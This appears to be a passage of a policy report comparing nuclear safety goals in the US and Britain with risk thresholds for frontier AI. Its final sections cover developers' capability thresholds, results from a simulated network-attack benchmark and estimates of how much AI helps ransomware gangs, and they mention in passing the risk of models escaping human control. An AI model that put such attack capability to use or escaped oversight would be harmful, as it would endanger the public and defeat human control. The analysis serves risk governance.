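Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors advanced reactors, made the most technical case against putting the QHOs in the rule. In *Draft for the NRC's Rulemaking on Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, Stein (2022) argued that a performance-based rule needs a standard that regulators can check against a plant's actual performance. The QHOs' limits are much too small to check this way. About 156 in every 100,000 Americans died of cancer in 2018, so the cancer QHO's limit of 0.1% of that rate is about 0.16 deaths per 100,000. The statistical uncertainty in local cancer rates is generally about 4 deaths per 100,000, or 25 times as much.

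The NRC had already found out how hard it would be to measure cancer risk near nuclear facilities. It spent $1.5 million planning a National Academy of Sciences study, then canceled it before an $8 million pilot phase because the results were unlikely to answer the basic questions about risk.

A rough calculation supports Stein. If 50,000 people live within 10 miles of a plant, about 100 of them die each year of cancer from other causes. A plant exactly at the cancer objective would add an average of 0.1 deaths a year, while chance alone typically moves the total up or down by about 10. The added deaths would take about 40,000 years to exceed twice the chance variation, even if nothing else about the population changed.

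The risk of reactor accidents is even harder to judge this way, because it does not produce a small, steady number of deaths. Suppose a plant's true large early release frequency is 1 in 1,000 a year, 100 times the NRC's benchmark. The plant still has a 96% chance of running for 40 years without such a release. Without one, its neighbors would be as healthy as people elsewhere, and a regulator who relied on measured harm would conclude that the plant was safe.

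Stein's facts are therefore right, but they are a stronger objection to measuring safety by its results than to using the QHOs to judge a design. White explains that a regulator can monitor a coal plant's emissions and order corrections because the harm is frequent and each instance is small. When a single accident could do unacceptable harm, the regulator has to limit the calculated risk in advance. Stein himself accepted that risk calculations are useful for designing a plant.

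Stein's alternative has the same problem. He proposed using radiation dose, which instruments can measure during routine operation, and suggested a "dose-risk profile" to account for the significance of each risk. But the dose from an accident that has not happened has to be calculated. Judging how much that dose matters also requires estimating how often the accident would occur, which is the least certain part of a PRA. Compliance with the 25 rem criterion for design-basis accidents cannot be measured in operation either, but few people would call the criterion useless for that reason.

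The NRC answered a similar comment more briefly, saying that under the definitions the commissioners approved in 1999, a performance measure can be either measurable or calculable. The term can therefore apply to a calculated result, but the definition doesn't establish whether the calculation can be trusted.

It would be fairer to require that competent analysts who study the same design get similar answers, and that owners check the assumptions once the plant is running. PRAs have often failed the first requirement, as the tenfold differences between Callaway and Wolf Creek showed. For the second, owners can count equipment failures. The staff's draft would have gone further and made each owner run a "facility safety program" to periodically reassess hazards such as floods and consider affordable ways to reduce the risk. The commissioners removed it. Caputo objected that existing plants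 had no such requirement and that owners would pay for it without any benefit. Owners must still keep their risk evaluations up to date, but, as at existing plants, the NRC is mainly responsible for noticing that a hazard has become worse.

### Complaints about the missing number

The ACRS took both sides at different times. In a 2022 letter to the NRC, the committee warned that the QHOs did not fully capture the value and risk of nuclear technologies, and that using them could inhibit innovation. A year later, Petti told the commissioners that including the QHOs in the rule would not make it stricter, because advanced reactors would have ample margin. These views are compatible if the QHOs are easy to meet but measure the wrong things. Even specialists found the debate hard to follow. According to an NRC transcript, George Apostolakis told an ACRS working group that he had to spend a lot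 of time trying to understand the positions of the staff and the Nuclear Energy Institute.

The QHOs can be too easy for small reactors to meet. The institute reported that several microreactor developers expect no credible accident to expose anyone off-site to more than 100 rem, which analysts use as the threshold for prompt death. The prompt-death objective would not limit those reactors at all. If the worst accident at a small reactor gave 1 rem to everyone within 10 miles, the plant would meet the cancer objective even if that accident happened once in 290 years, based on the NRC's cancer risk of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴ per rem. Few people would call that an appropriate level of safety, and operating reactors are supposed to keep core damage less frequent than once in 10,000 years. A different metric may therefore be stricter than the QHOs as well as more convenient.

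The Union of Concerned Scientists, Edwin Lyman's organization, objected to leaving the choice open. It told the NRC that the requirement was too vague and subjective, and would complicate the agency's aim of making new reactors about as safe as existing ones. The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety. It offered little support beyond pointing to the quantitative health objectives (QHOs) and their surrogates, which applicants do not have to use. Even a reactor that met the QHOs could be less safe than existing ones, because probabilistic risk assessments suggest that most existing plants are well within them.

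The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* calls the final rule a substantive step forward but criticizes it from the other direction, for containing no clear definition of "safe enough". The institute expects most applicants to choose established benchmarks to reduce the risk of rejection, which would create "an implicit standard without the clarity of an explicit one". Its position is consistent with Stein's, since he wanted a different standard rather than none. But its complaint also shows that developers lost a limit on the regulator when the commissioners rejected the QHOs. The staff cannot easily ask for ten times as much safety from a plant that meets a binding number.

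The lack of a number for acceptable societal risk matters most for reactors near cities. Part 53 lets an applicant propose a site in a populated center of more than about 25,000 people by comparing the risks and benefits to society. Bernthal objected in 1986 that a reactor in Central Park could satisfy the health objectives, but this concern was mostly theoretical under the older rules because the NRC preferred remote sites. Under Part 53, an applicant who chose the health objectives as the metric would still need to assess societal risk separately, and neither the objectives nor the siting rule sets a numerical limit on it.

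### Pressure for speed

President Trump's May 2025 order on the NRC, Executive Order 14300, left less time to work out what the new standard means. It directed the agency to set an 18-month deadline for deciding applications to build and operate new reactors. It also directed the agency to reduce the ACRS to the minimum the law requires and to focus the committee's reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues.

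A novel risk metric still seems to deserve the ACRS's attention. The committee's members were discussing measures of total risk in 1980, and their public letters have been a major source of independent criticism of the staff's proposals. Some of this work has become less visible. The committee says in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a July letter on the agency's wider reforms, that it had discussed the topics with the staff in closed sessions over the previous six months.

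In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress also encouraged developers to try Part 53 by offering an award to cover the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete the process. The award may attract a company that would otherwise have used the older rules, but it doesn't reward anyone for developing a better metric. With an 18-month deadline, both the applicant and the staff would save time by using the QHOs. If the first few applicants do so, the staff will have precedents for what counts as "an appropriate level of safety", and a later applicant who proposes a weaker objective will have to explain why. The QHOs could then work much like the limit that the commissioners rejected, except that opponents could challenge them at each hearing.

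## Britain's numerical targets beside the duty to reduce risk

In Britain, the owner of a nuclear plant must keep reducing its risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, has also set numerical risk levels to guide its inspectors, but an owner who meets them all may still have to reduce risk further. In 2025 a government taskforce argued that the industry and its regulators had applied the system so cautiously that they had raised the cost of British reactors for little benefit, and ministers promised to change the system.

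### The duty and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires every employer to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Regulators usually use the term "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which involves the same tests. Under section 40 of the Act, an employer accused of breaking the duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

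The usual test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which a miner died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal said an employer should weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer could leave the risk in place only if it showed a "gross disproportion" between the two. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

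The courts have not applied this test consistently. In an earlier case, the court asked only whether the precautions were disproportionate to the risk. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about factory noise, discussed in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". The taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), says that some lawyers consider this remark binding and others do not.

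Regulators expect nuclear owners first to follow "relevant good practice", the established standards and methods for controlling a particular danger. The next question is whether anything further is reasonably practicable. An owner may use cost-benefit analysis to support the case that nothing is, but it should not be the whole argument. Owners seldom begin with a calculation, and most argue qualitatively.

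### The levels of tolerable risk

Britain's numerical targets originated in a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor on the Suffolk coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1987 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the nuclear regulator's parent body, publish guidelines on tolerable risk from nuclear power. The HSE published them in 1988, revised them in 1992 and extended the approach to all industries in 2001.

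The framework divides risks into three regions. A risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A risk below 1 in a million a year is "broadly acceptable" for either group. Risks between these limits are tolerable if the owner has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable.

ONR applies this framework in its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use to judge an owner's safety case. For each of several measures of risk, the guidance sets a basic safety level (BSL), which marks the edge of the unacceptable region, and a lower basic safety objective (BSO), which marks the edge of the broadly acceptable one. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of the next edition, gives these values for accidents:

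| Measure | BSL (per year) | Lower level (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death for any individual, on or off the site | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Accidents at the site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Accidents at one facility that give someone off the site more than 100 rem | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Accidents at one facility that give someone off the site 1 to 10 rem | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |

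Together, the two American health objectives allow a person living near a plant a risk of about 2.5 in a million a year, which is between the British levels for an individual, much closer to the lower one. The comparison is rough because the American objectives average the risk over everyone within a certain distance, while ONR considers a hypothetical person at a particular place. ONR also asks for best estimates, whereas the NRC uses mean values, which can give more weight to unlikely but much higher risks.

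The measure for 100 deaths has no American equivalent, and it partly addresses Bernthal's objection about a reactor in Central Park. At the British rate of 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 person-rem, a collective dose of 200,000 person-rem would cause 100 deaths. A release could reach that dose far more easily in a city than in the countryside, so an urban reactor would need a lower accident frequency to meet the same level. The measure also covers the whole site, so an owner cannot meet it by counting each reactor separately. But it counts an accident that kills 10,000 people the same as one that kills 100, whereas the American advisory committee's 1980 proposal gave large accidents extra weight.

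None of these measures includes contaminated land. The draft covers it in a separate principle, under which owners should show that they have "practically eliminated" any release that would require protective measures unlimited in time or area. They can show either that such a release is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. The second option requires both probabilistic and deterministic arguments, and the principle sets no frequency for "extremely unlikely".

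### What inspectors do at each level

The BSLs resemble the upper limit that the American advisory committee wanted in 1998 and Travers opposed, but most of them are not legal limits. The exceptions are the annual dose limits for normal operation, 2 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public.

ONR expects a new plant to meet every BSL. An old plant that exceeds one may keep running if the owner can show that nothing more is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting it down or restricting its operation.

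Between the two levels, inspectors look for further improvements. Below the lower level, the BSO, they only check that the risk estimate is credible, because more scrutiny would be a poor use of ONR's time. The levels affect how much effort ONR puts into a risk, but they do not determine whether the owner has obeyed the law. Even at a plant that meets every BSO, the Act requires the owner to make a cheap improvement if one is available. An owner may also be entitled to stop above a BSO if the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

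The draft has a principle for temporary increases in risk that would have been useful at Davis-Besse. An owner should not justify a period of higher risk only by its short duration, a numerical estimate, or averaging the risk over a longer time. Inspectors should also be wary of an owner who keeps extending the period. Under this principle, the NRC's seven-week calculation could not by itself have justified delaying the inspection. British law would also have required the owner to show that an earlier inspection was not reasonably practicable.

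### One improvement at three plants

Suppose a modification would cost £3 million and prevent an accident that would otherwise happen once in 20,000 years. The accident would kill fewer than 100 people, but would do £500 million of harm, including the value of the lives lost, evacuation and cleanup. The modification is worth

£500 million ÷ 20,000 = £25,000 a year,

or £1 million over 40 years without discounting. It costs three times as much as it is worth.

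Whether this is grossly disproportionate depends on the plant's existing risk. According to Fingleton, people in the industry have taken the test to mean that the cost must be 10 times the benefit if a plant is at the BSL, but only equal to the benefit if it is at the BSO. No formula fixes the factor in between. If it rises evenly on a logarithmic scale, the results for three plants are:

| Individual's risk of death (per year) | Disproportion factor | Most the owner must spend | Is the £3 million modification required? |
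|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ (at the BSL) | 10 | £10 million | Yes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 | £3.2 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 10⁻⁶ (at the BSO) | 1 | £1 million | No |

If the same modification cost £400,000, all three owners would have to make it, including the one whose plant was already at the BSO.

The factor also provides some protection against a bad estimate. If the accident were five times as frequent as the analysts thought, the £3 million modification would be worth £5 million. The first two owners would have made it anyway, but the third would not, because the factor falls as the estimated risk falls. This is a weakness in the British scheme, since an unnoticed mistake in the model can distort a very low estimate most.

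The NRC would probably treat all three plants alike. It has to justify requiring an improvement, whereas in Britain the owner has to justify leaving one out. The £3 million modification would fail the NRC's cost test unless adequate protection required it, and even the £400,000 version might not provide a "substantial" increase in protection.

The difference also affects owners who want to remove equipment. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner may replace an automatic pump with a portable one partly because the increase in risk is small. A British owner would have to show that keeping the automatic pump was not reasonably practicable. If the pump was cheap to keep, a small increase in risk would not be enough to justify replacing it.

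The two systems are more alike in practice than this comparison suggests. An American plant that meets the safety goals faces few new requirements, and a British plant below the BSO faces few demands from inspectors. But the British owner remains legally responsible for any reasonable improvement it missed, and a court may consider whether it missed one after an accident, when the improvement looks obvious. British owners therefore have a reason to do more than the test requires.

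### The case that Britain spends too much

The Prime Minister's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, reported in November 2025. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and considered regulation a central cause of the industry's relative decline, though not the only one. It argued that regulators and owners paid too much attention to "as low as" and too little to "reasonably practicable". Owners found it easier to add equipment than to argue with an inspector, and each new design then became the good practice expected of the next.

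The report's main numerical example is the BSO for the dose that anyone off the site receives in normal operation. ONR derived it from the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and a cancer risk of 5% per sievert (1 sievert is 100 rem):

10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sievert, or 0.002 rem a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 0.27 rem a year from all sources, mostly natural background radiation and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.008 rem. Fingleton concluded that the objective was far too strict.

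The comparison with background radiation is weaker than it looks. At the same cancer risk per rem, background radiation of 0.27 rem a year gives a yearly risk of death of about 1.4 in 10,000, which is above the level that Britain calls unacceptable when an industry imposes it on the public. People tolerate background radiation largely because they cannot avoid it. The report also contrasts the BSO with the planning figures of 0.01 to 0.03 rem that Canadian and Japanese operators use. Those figures are design ceilings, and operators must still try to reduce doses below them, whereas the regulator stops asking for reductions once doses are below the BSO. The British figure is not so unusual, since the closest American equivalent, the NRC's stopping rule for routine releases, starts at a few thousandths of a rem.

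Fingleton's better argument is that designers treat BSOs as targets. ONR says a BSO is a guide for inspectors, but it also says that the BSOs "reflect modern standards and expectations". ONR lowered its dose objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though its estimates of the risk had barely changed. If ONR lowers the objectives when performance improves, and designers then aim for the new ones, the standard can become stricter indefinitely without anyone deciding that the old one was unsafe.

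Two examples from the British review of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor support this complaint. Some inspectors challenged the position of the spent fuel pool because Sizewell B, a different type of reactor, had a 30-centimeter limit on how high workers could lift fuel containers. One proposed alternative was a ramp 230 meters long. ONR accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense. The designers also added expensive air filters that reduced the dose by only one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

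The existing legal test would probably not have required the filters. If the public limit applies, they lowered each exposed person's yearly risk of death by about 5 in a billion. Even if a million people benefited, the filters would have prevented one death every 200 years on average. With each life valued at £2 million, this benefit is worth £10,000 a year, or £100,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. An owner who made this calculation could have refused to install them.

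The filters are therefore better evidence of timid owners and poor analysis than of a defective law. Under the same law, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for less demanding earthquake protection on a new building. The taskforce blamed culture as well as legislation. To let contributors speak openly, it did not cite the evidence for its case studies, so outsiders cannot easily check how typical those cases are.

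### What the taskforce proposed

Three of the taskforce's 47 recommendations concern how the numerical targets relate to the duty to reduce risk. Recommendation 6 would have the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector, because the definition depends on how society values the benefits and dangers. Ministers would also direct regulators to treat a broadly acceptable risk as ALARP unless there were strong and compelling reasons not to. Recommendation 7 would have regulators revise their numerical targets to match. Recommendation 8 would replace the gross disproportion test with a test of what is proportionate.

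Recommendation 6 would make the British system much more like the American one. Inspectors would presume that the owner of the third plant in the example had done enough, even if the modification cost only £400,000. The taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level below which the duty would always be satisfied, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override.

Recommendation 8 would matter most at more dangerous plants. The taskforce wanted the test of what is "proportionate" to consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, the cost and difficulty of the measure, and any official guidance. It did not go as far as saying that the cost should not exceed the benefit, which would have let even the owner of the plant at the BSL refuse the £3 million modification. Regulators could still demand more where the risk was high, but they would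 have less precedent for deciding how much.

Under the last consideration on its list, regulators would also ask whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. Fingleton estimated that each new reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas. At an assumed £200 a tonne, a month's delay would cost £80 million. If the £3 million modification caused such a delay, it would cost £83 million in total and fail the test even at the BSL. Delay does cause harm, but counting it this way would make the demands on a plant weakest when its owner was furthest behind schedule. The problem would be smaller if the government considered these wider benefits when it set the general level of tolerable risk, as the taskforce wanted.

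### The government's response

On November 26, 2025, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the sector to treat time as a risk factor. According to the UK government's published instructions, people who judged that further protection offered only marginal benefit should record that judgment and move on. The accompanying guidance, *Ways of Working*, set out principles for applying ALARP within existing law.

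The UK government published its full response, *Building our nuclear nation*, in March 2026. It accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations, but Minhinick's commentary for a law firm, also titled *Building our nuclear nation*, notes that the government will not carry out all of them as proposed. On risk, for example, the government promised an expert panel to define the terms of the framework for nuclear plants by June, instead of immediately directing regulators to presume that low risks are ALARP. Regulators would then "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's advice, and ministers would act if this did not achieve enough. The government ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the overall framework or the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to dose.

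It also promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, whereas the taskforce had wanted to abandon the phrase. A definition would at least reduce confusion. The response itself reverses the test in *Edwards*, which is whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, by describing the duty as applying if the benefit is not grossly disproportionate to the cost.

Another promise was to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. Barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), questioned how much the reforms might weaken regulatory independence. The concern is reasonable, because a regulator with a duty to support growth may find it harder to refuse a plant that the government badly wants.

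Salisbury CND's *Sophie Bolt (CND)* (2026) quotes the general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who said that cutting regulations would make the industry more dangerous and compared the plan with President Trump's treatment of the NRC. The effect on safety depends on which requirements are cut. Dropping filters like those on the boiling-water reactor would barely change anyone's risk, but weakening the test for preventing severe accidents could increase it substantially.

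### ONR's new focus levels

ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, welcomed the government's acceptance of the recommendations. ONR had already acknowledged that industry and regulators had sometimes interpreted SFAIRP in ways that led to disproportionate outcomes. In June 2026 it replaced two guides on safety cases with a simpler one (ONR, *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

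The July draft of the Safety Assessment Principles goes further. In its consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed renaming the BSOs "regulatory focus levels" and its numerical targets "risk indicators", to make clear that owners need not design to them. Inspectors should not seek further improvements once a plant meets the focus levels. ONR also raised several of the dose values:

| Measure | 2014 objective (rem) | Proposed focus level (rem) |
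|---|---|---|
| Yearly dose to workers who do not handle radiation | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Dose from design-basis accidents, on the site | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Dose from design-basis accidents, off the site | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The new names address the taskforce's best argument, but they may not change much by themselves. Designers treated the old objectives as targets despite ONR's explanations. A designer who wants quick approval still has good reason to aim for the level at which inspectors stop asking questions, though that level would now be easier to reach.

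The dose figure for the public no longer follows from the risk framework. At 5% per sievert, the new figure of 0.01 rem a year gives a risk of 5 in a million, but the draft keeps the broadly acceptable level at 1 in a million and still describes the focus level as the boundary of the broadly acceptable region. ONR justified the new figure by the doses found around nuclear sites, how accurately those doses can be measured, and the designs of modern plants. These are sensible reasons for deciding where to send inspectors, but they do not show that the public accepts a risk five times higher. The frequencies for fatal accidents did not change.

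ONR planned to revise the risk framework again once it had the expert panel's findings, and to publish the final principles by the end of 2026. The findings were late. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the government's clarification of the risk definitions was more than 90 days overdue. The Centre for British Progress had assessed the program and found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR had meanwhile published a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe.

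Changes to the law were slower still. *Nuclear Power*, a written answer to Parliament in June from the energy minister (Shanks, 2026), said only that a Nuclear Regulation Bill would come "when Parliamentary time allows". The government had intended to settle the meaning of gross disproportion by the end of 2026, but in late November *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) gave the end of 2027 as the target for the whole overhaul. Until the law changes, owners must apply the test from *Edwards* without an official disproportion factor. The choice of factor could matter more than any of the new dose levels. If Parliament set it at 2 for every plant, none of the three owners in the example would have to make the £3 million modification, but the owner at the BSO would have to spend up to twice as much on other improvements as it does now.

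## Risk numbers available for frontier AI

Governments and companies have begun to ask how much risk is acceptable from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They worry mainly that these models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could escape human control. The European Union and the American states that regulate these models have not set a numerical limit on those risks. Developers instead act on capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, and a few research groups have estimated the harm that might follow from those capabilities.

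### Proposals for a limit

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both capabilities and risk estimates. A company would first set a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It would then model how harm could occur, find the capabilities at which the risk would exceed the limit, and make those its capability thresholds. It would rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions, because tests of what a model can do are much more reliable than risk estimates. The risk threshold should inform decisions without determining them. The proposal resembles the NRC's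 use of its safety goals to judge general requirements instead of individual plants.

Suppose an AI model is allowed to add at most 10 expected deaths a year from biological attacks, people attempt five attacks a year, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The AI model could then raise an attacker's chance of success by at most 10 ÷ (5 × 10,000), or 0.02 percentage points. No practical trial could detect a change that small, so the developer would have to infer it from a model of the attack.

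Koessler and colleagues argued that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also lets a company compare the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same units. They conceded that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and suggested that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

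They did not propose a figure. Many regulators accept a 1 in a million yearly risk of death for an individual, but they differ on large accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, so copying other industries would still leave a wide range of limits to choose from. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that regulators eventually use a democratic process to set the limit as a product of probability and severity. No developer had explicitly set a limit in that form.

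### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set a threshold for the severity of a catastrophic risk but not for its probability. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), both laws define a catastrophic risk as one of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. California can penalize a developer for violating the developer's own safety framework, but not for exceeding a limit that applies to everyone. A developer with a lax framework can therefore comply more easily than one with a strict one.

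The EU's AI Act requires risk management to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Developers can use the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 to show that they comply. Its signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to these tiers. They must justify their conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Code sets no maximum level of risk.

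The AI Act also does not specify what analysts should count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event's probability analysts measure. If one conversation in a billion leads to a serious injury, each conversation is very safe, but a system that holds 10 billion conversations a year causes about 10 serious injuries in that time.

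### Capability thresholds as surrogates

Anterola and colleagues compared the thresholds of three leading developers. The table paraphrases the lower level at each company:

| Developer and framework | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (February and April 2026) | No threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could be catastrophic |
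| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important vulnerabilities automatically | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats |

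None of these thresholds follows from a stated level of harm. Google DeepMind comes closest by referring to expected harm, but it does not say how much harm is severe. Anterola and colleagues call the developers' methods ad hoc and their justifications limited. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 7% for setting a risk tolerance because its framework contained capability thresholds but no maximum probability and severity.

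The wording can also be too imprecise to test a model against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help with biological weapons, identify a real concern but are not quantified enough for consistent enforcement. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether its Claude Opus 4.7 model had crossed the lower biological threshold. It added that, on a literal reading, many models already gave the "significant help" described in its higher threshold, which concerns weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risks it was worried about and that it would probably revise the text. Setting a threshold in advance loses much of its benefit if the developer can reinterpret it after testing a model.

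*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that developers also measure a model's contribution to risk against different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold uses a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021. A baseline that includes rival models already on the market changes with every release. If five developers, one after another, release models that each raise the risk by 10% over what was already available, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 61%.

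### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In April 2026, similar capabilities had different consequences under two companies' policies. Evaluators tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which no model had completed before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed its model as "High" in cyber capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so its model's higher score did not trigger any requirements under that policy.

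Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that any model should have stronger safeguards if it can complete the whole attack using at most 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). They fix the token limit because models succeed more often when they can process more text.

The rule would apply only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, a condition meant to keep one noisy result from deciding the matter. This doesn't work because, with the type of interval chosen, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. The rule can also miss a more capable model by chance, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all 10 attempts. Requiring a minimum success rate over many more attempts would be better, though someone would have to justify that rate.

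They also estimated the harm by multiplying the number of attempts at each type of attack by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI. Cybercrime costs the world roughly $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimated that it would cost about $68 billion a year more if anyone could pay to use a model as capable as Mythos Preview over the internet.

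The researchers compare this estimate with the $1 billion in the state laws. To stay below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them. The comparison is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge, because the laws refer to damage from a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total that comes mostly from small crimes. A 0.2% rise in worldwide cybercrime would cost $1 billion, so almost any widely used model that helped criminals at all would exceed a yearly limit of that size, including models that nobody considers catastrophic.

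The $68 billion estimate also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If better defenses canceled the whole gain to less skilled attackers, about $18 billion would remain. The lower figure is reassuring only if the rest of the model is sound, and the researchers themselves chose the values for how much AI helps each kind of attacker. They describe the result as an illustration, and their proposed minimum does not depend on it, so the estimate and the surrogate do not support each other.

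### Ransomware gangs and simulated experts

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has published the most detailed estimates. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack. In the one they document most fully, gangs of about 10 people break into small and medium-sized companies, steal their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, they estimated:

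| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

As in a PRA, they split the attack into steps and multiplied the probabilities. Gangs get into the network 60% of the time, then run their software 50% of the time, and so on through nine uncertain steps, for an overall success rate of 6.4%. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly harm is

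10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million.

Few of these inputs are direct measurements. To get 10 gangs, the researchers started with about 200 ransomware groups of the right size and assumed that 40% attack companies like these, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the remainder get in through a software vulnerability. Successful attacks leave more evidence than failed ones, and from that record the researchers estimated that each criminal carries out three or four successful attacks a year. A gang of 10 would then have about 35 successes a year, but the model's figure is only 13, so the baseline could be almost three times too low.

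To add AI, they used two sets of test problems for models, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts imagined a model that could solve problems up to a given difficulty, then estimated how many gangs there would be, how often each step would succeed, and other inputs. For each input they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again.

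The researchers approached 43 experts, but only nine took part, and they gave estimates only for the ransomware scenario above. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate regardless of how capable the model was. For all nine scenarios, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented specialists, such as a malware analyst and a defender of corporate networks.

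With the AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' estimates of harm in the ransomware scenario ranged from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion a year (5th to 95th percentile), with a most likely value of about $103 million. With AI that could solve every problem in both sets, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion and the most likely value about $196 million. The most likely value nearly doubles, but the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom in the first case and about 100 times in the second, so a regulator could not use these figures to tell whether a model was above or below a limit of, say, $150 million.

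The human experts expected much larger increases, in some cases by more than a factor of 10. The two groups agreed fairly well on the chance that each step would succeed but disagreed on quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage, for which the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower.

In two of the nine scenarios, one of them espionage by a powerful state, the estimated harm fell when attackers had AI from late 2025. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. That part of the decrease comes from the method and isn't evidence about espionage.

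Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers in decisions. The estimates also became outdated quickly. By July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of Cybench, which leaves little room for the inputs based on it to reflect further progress.

### Biological weapons and loss of control

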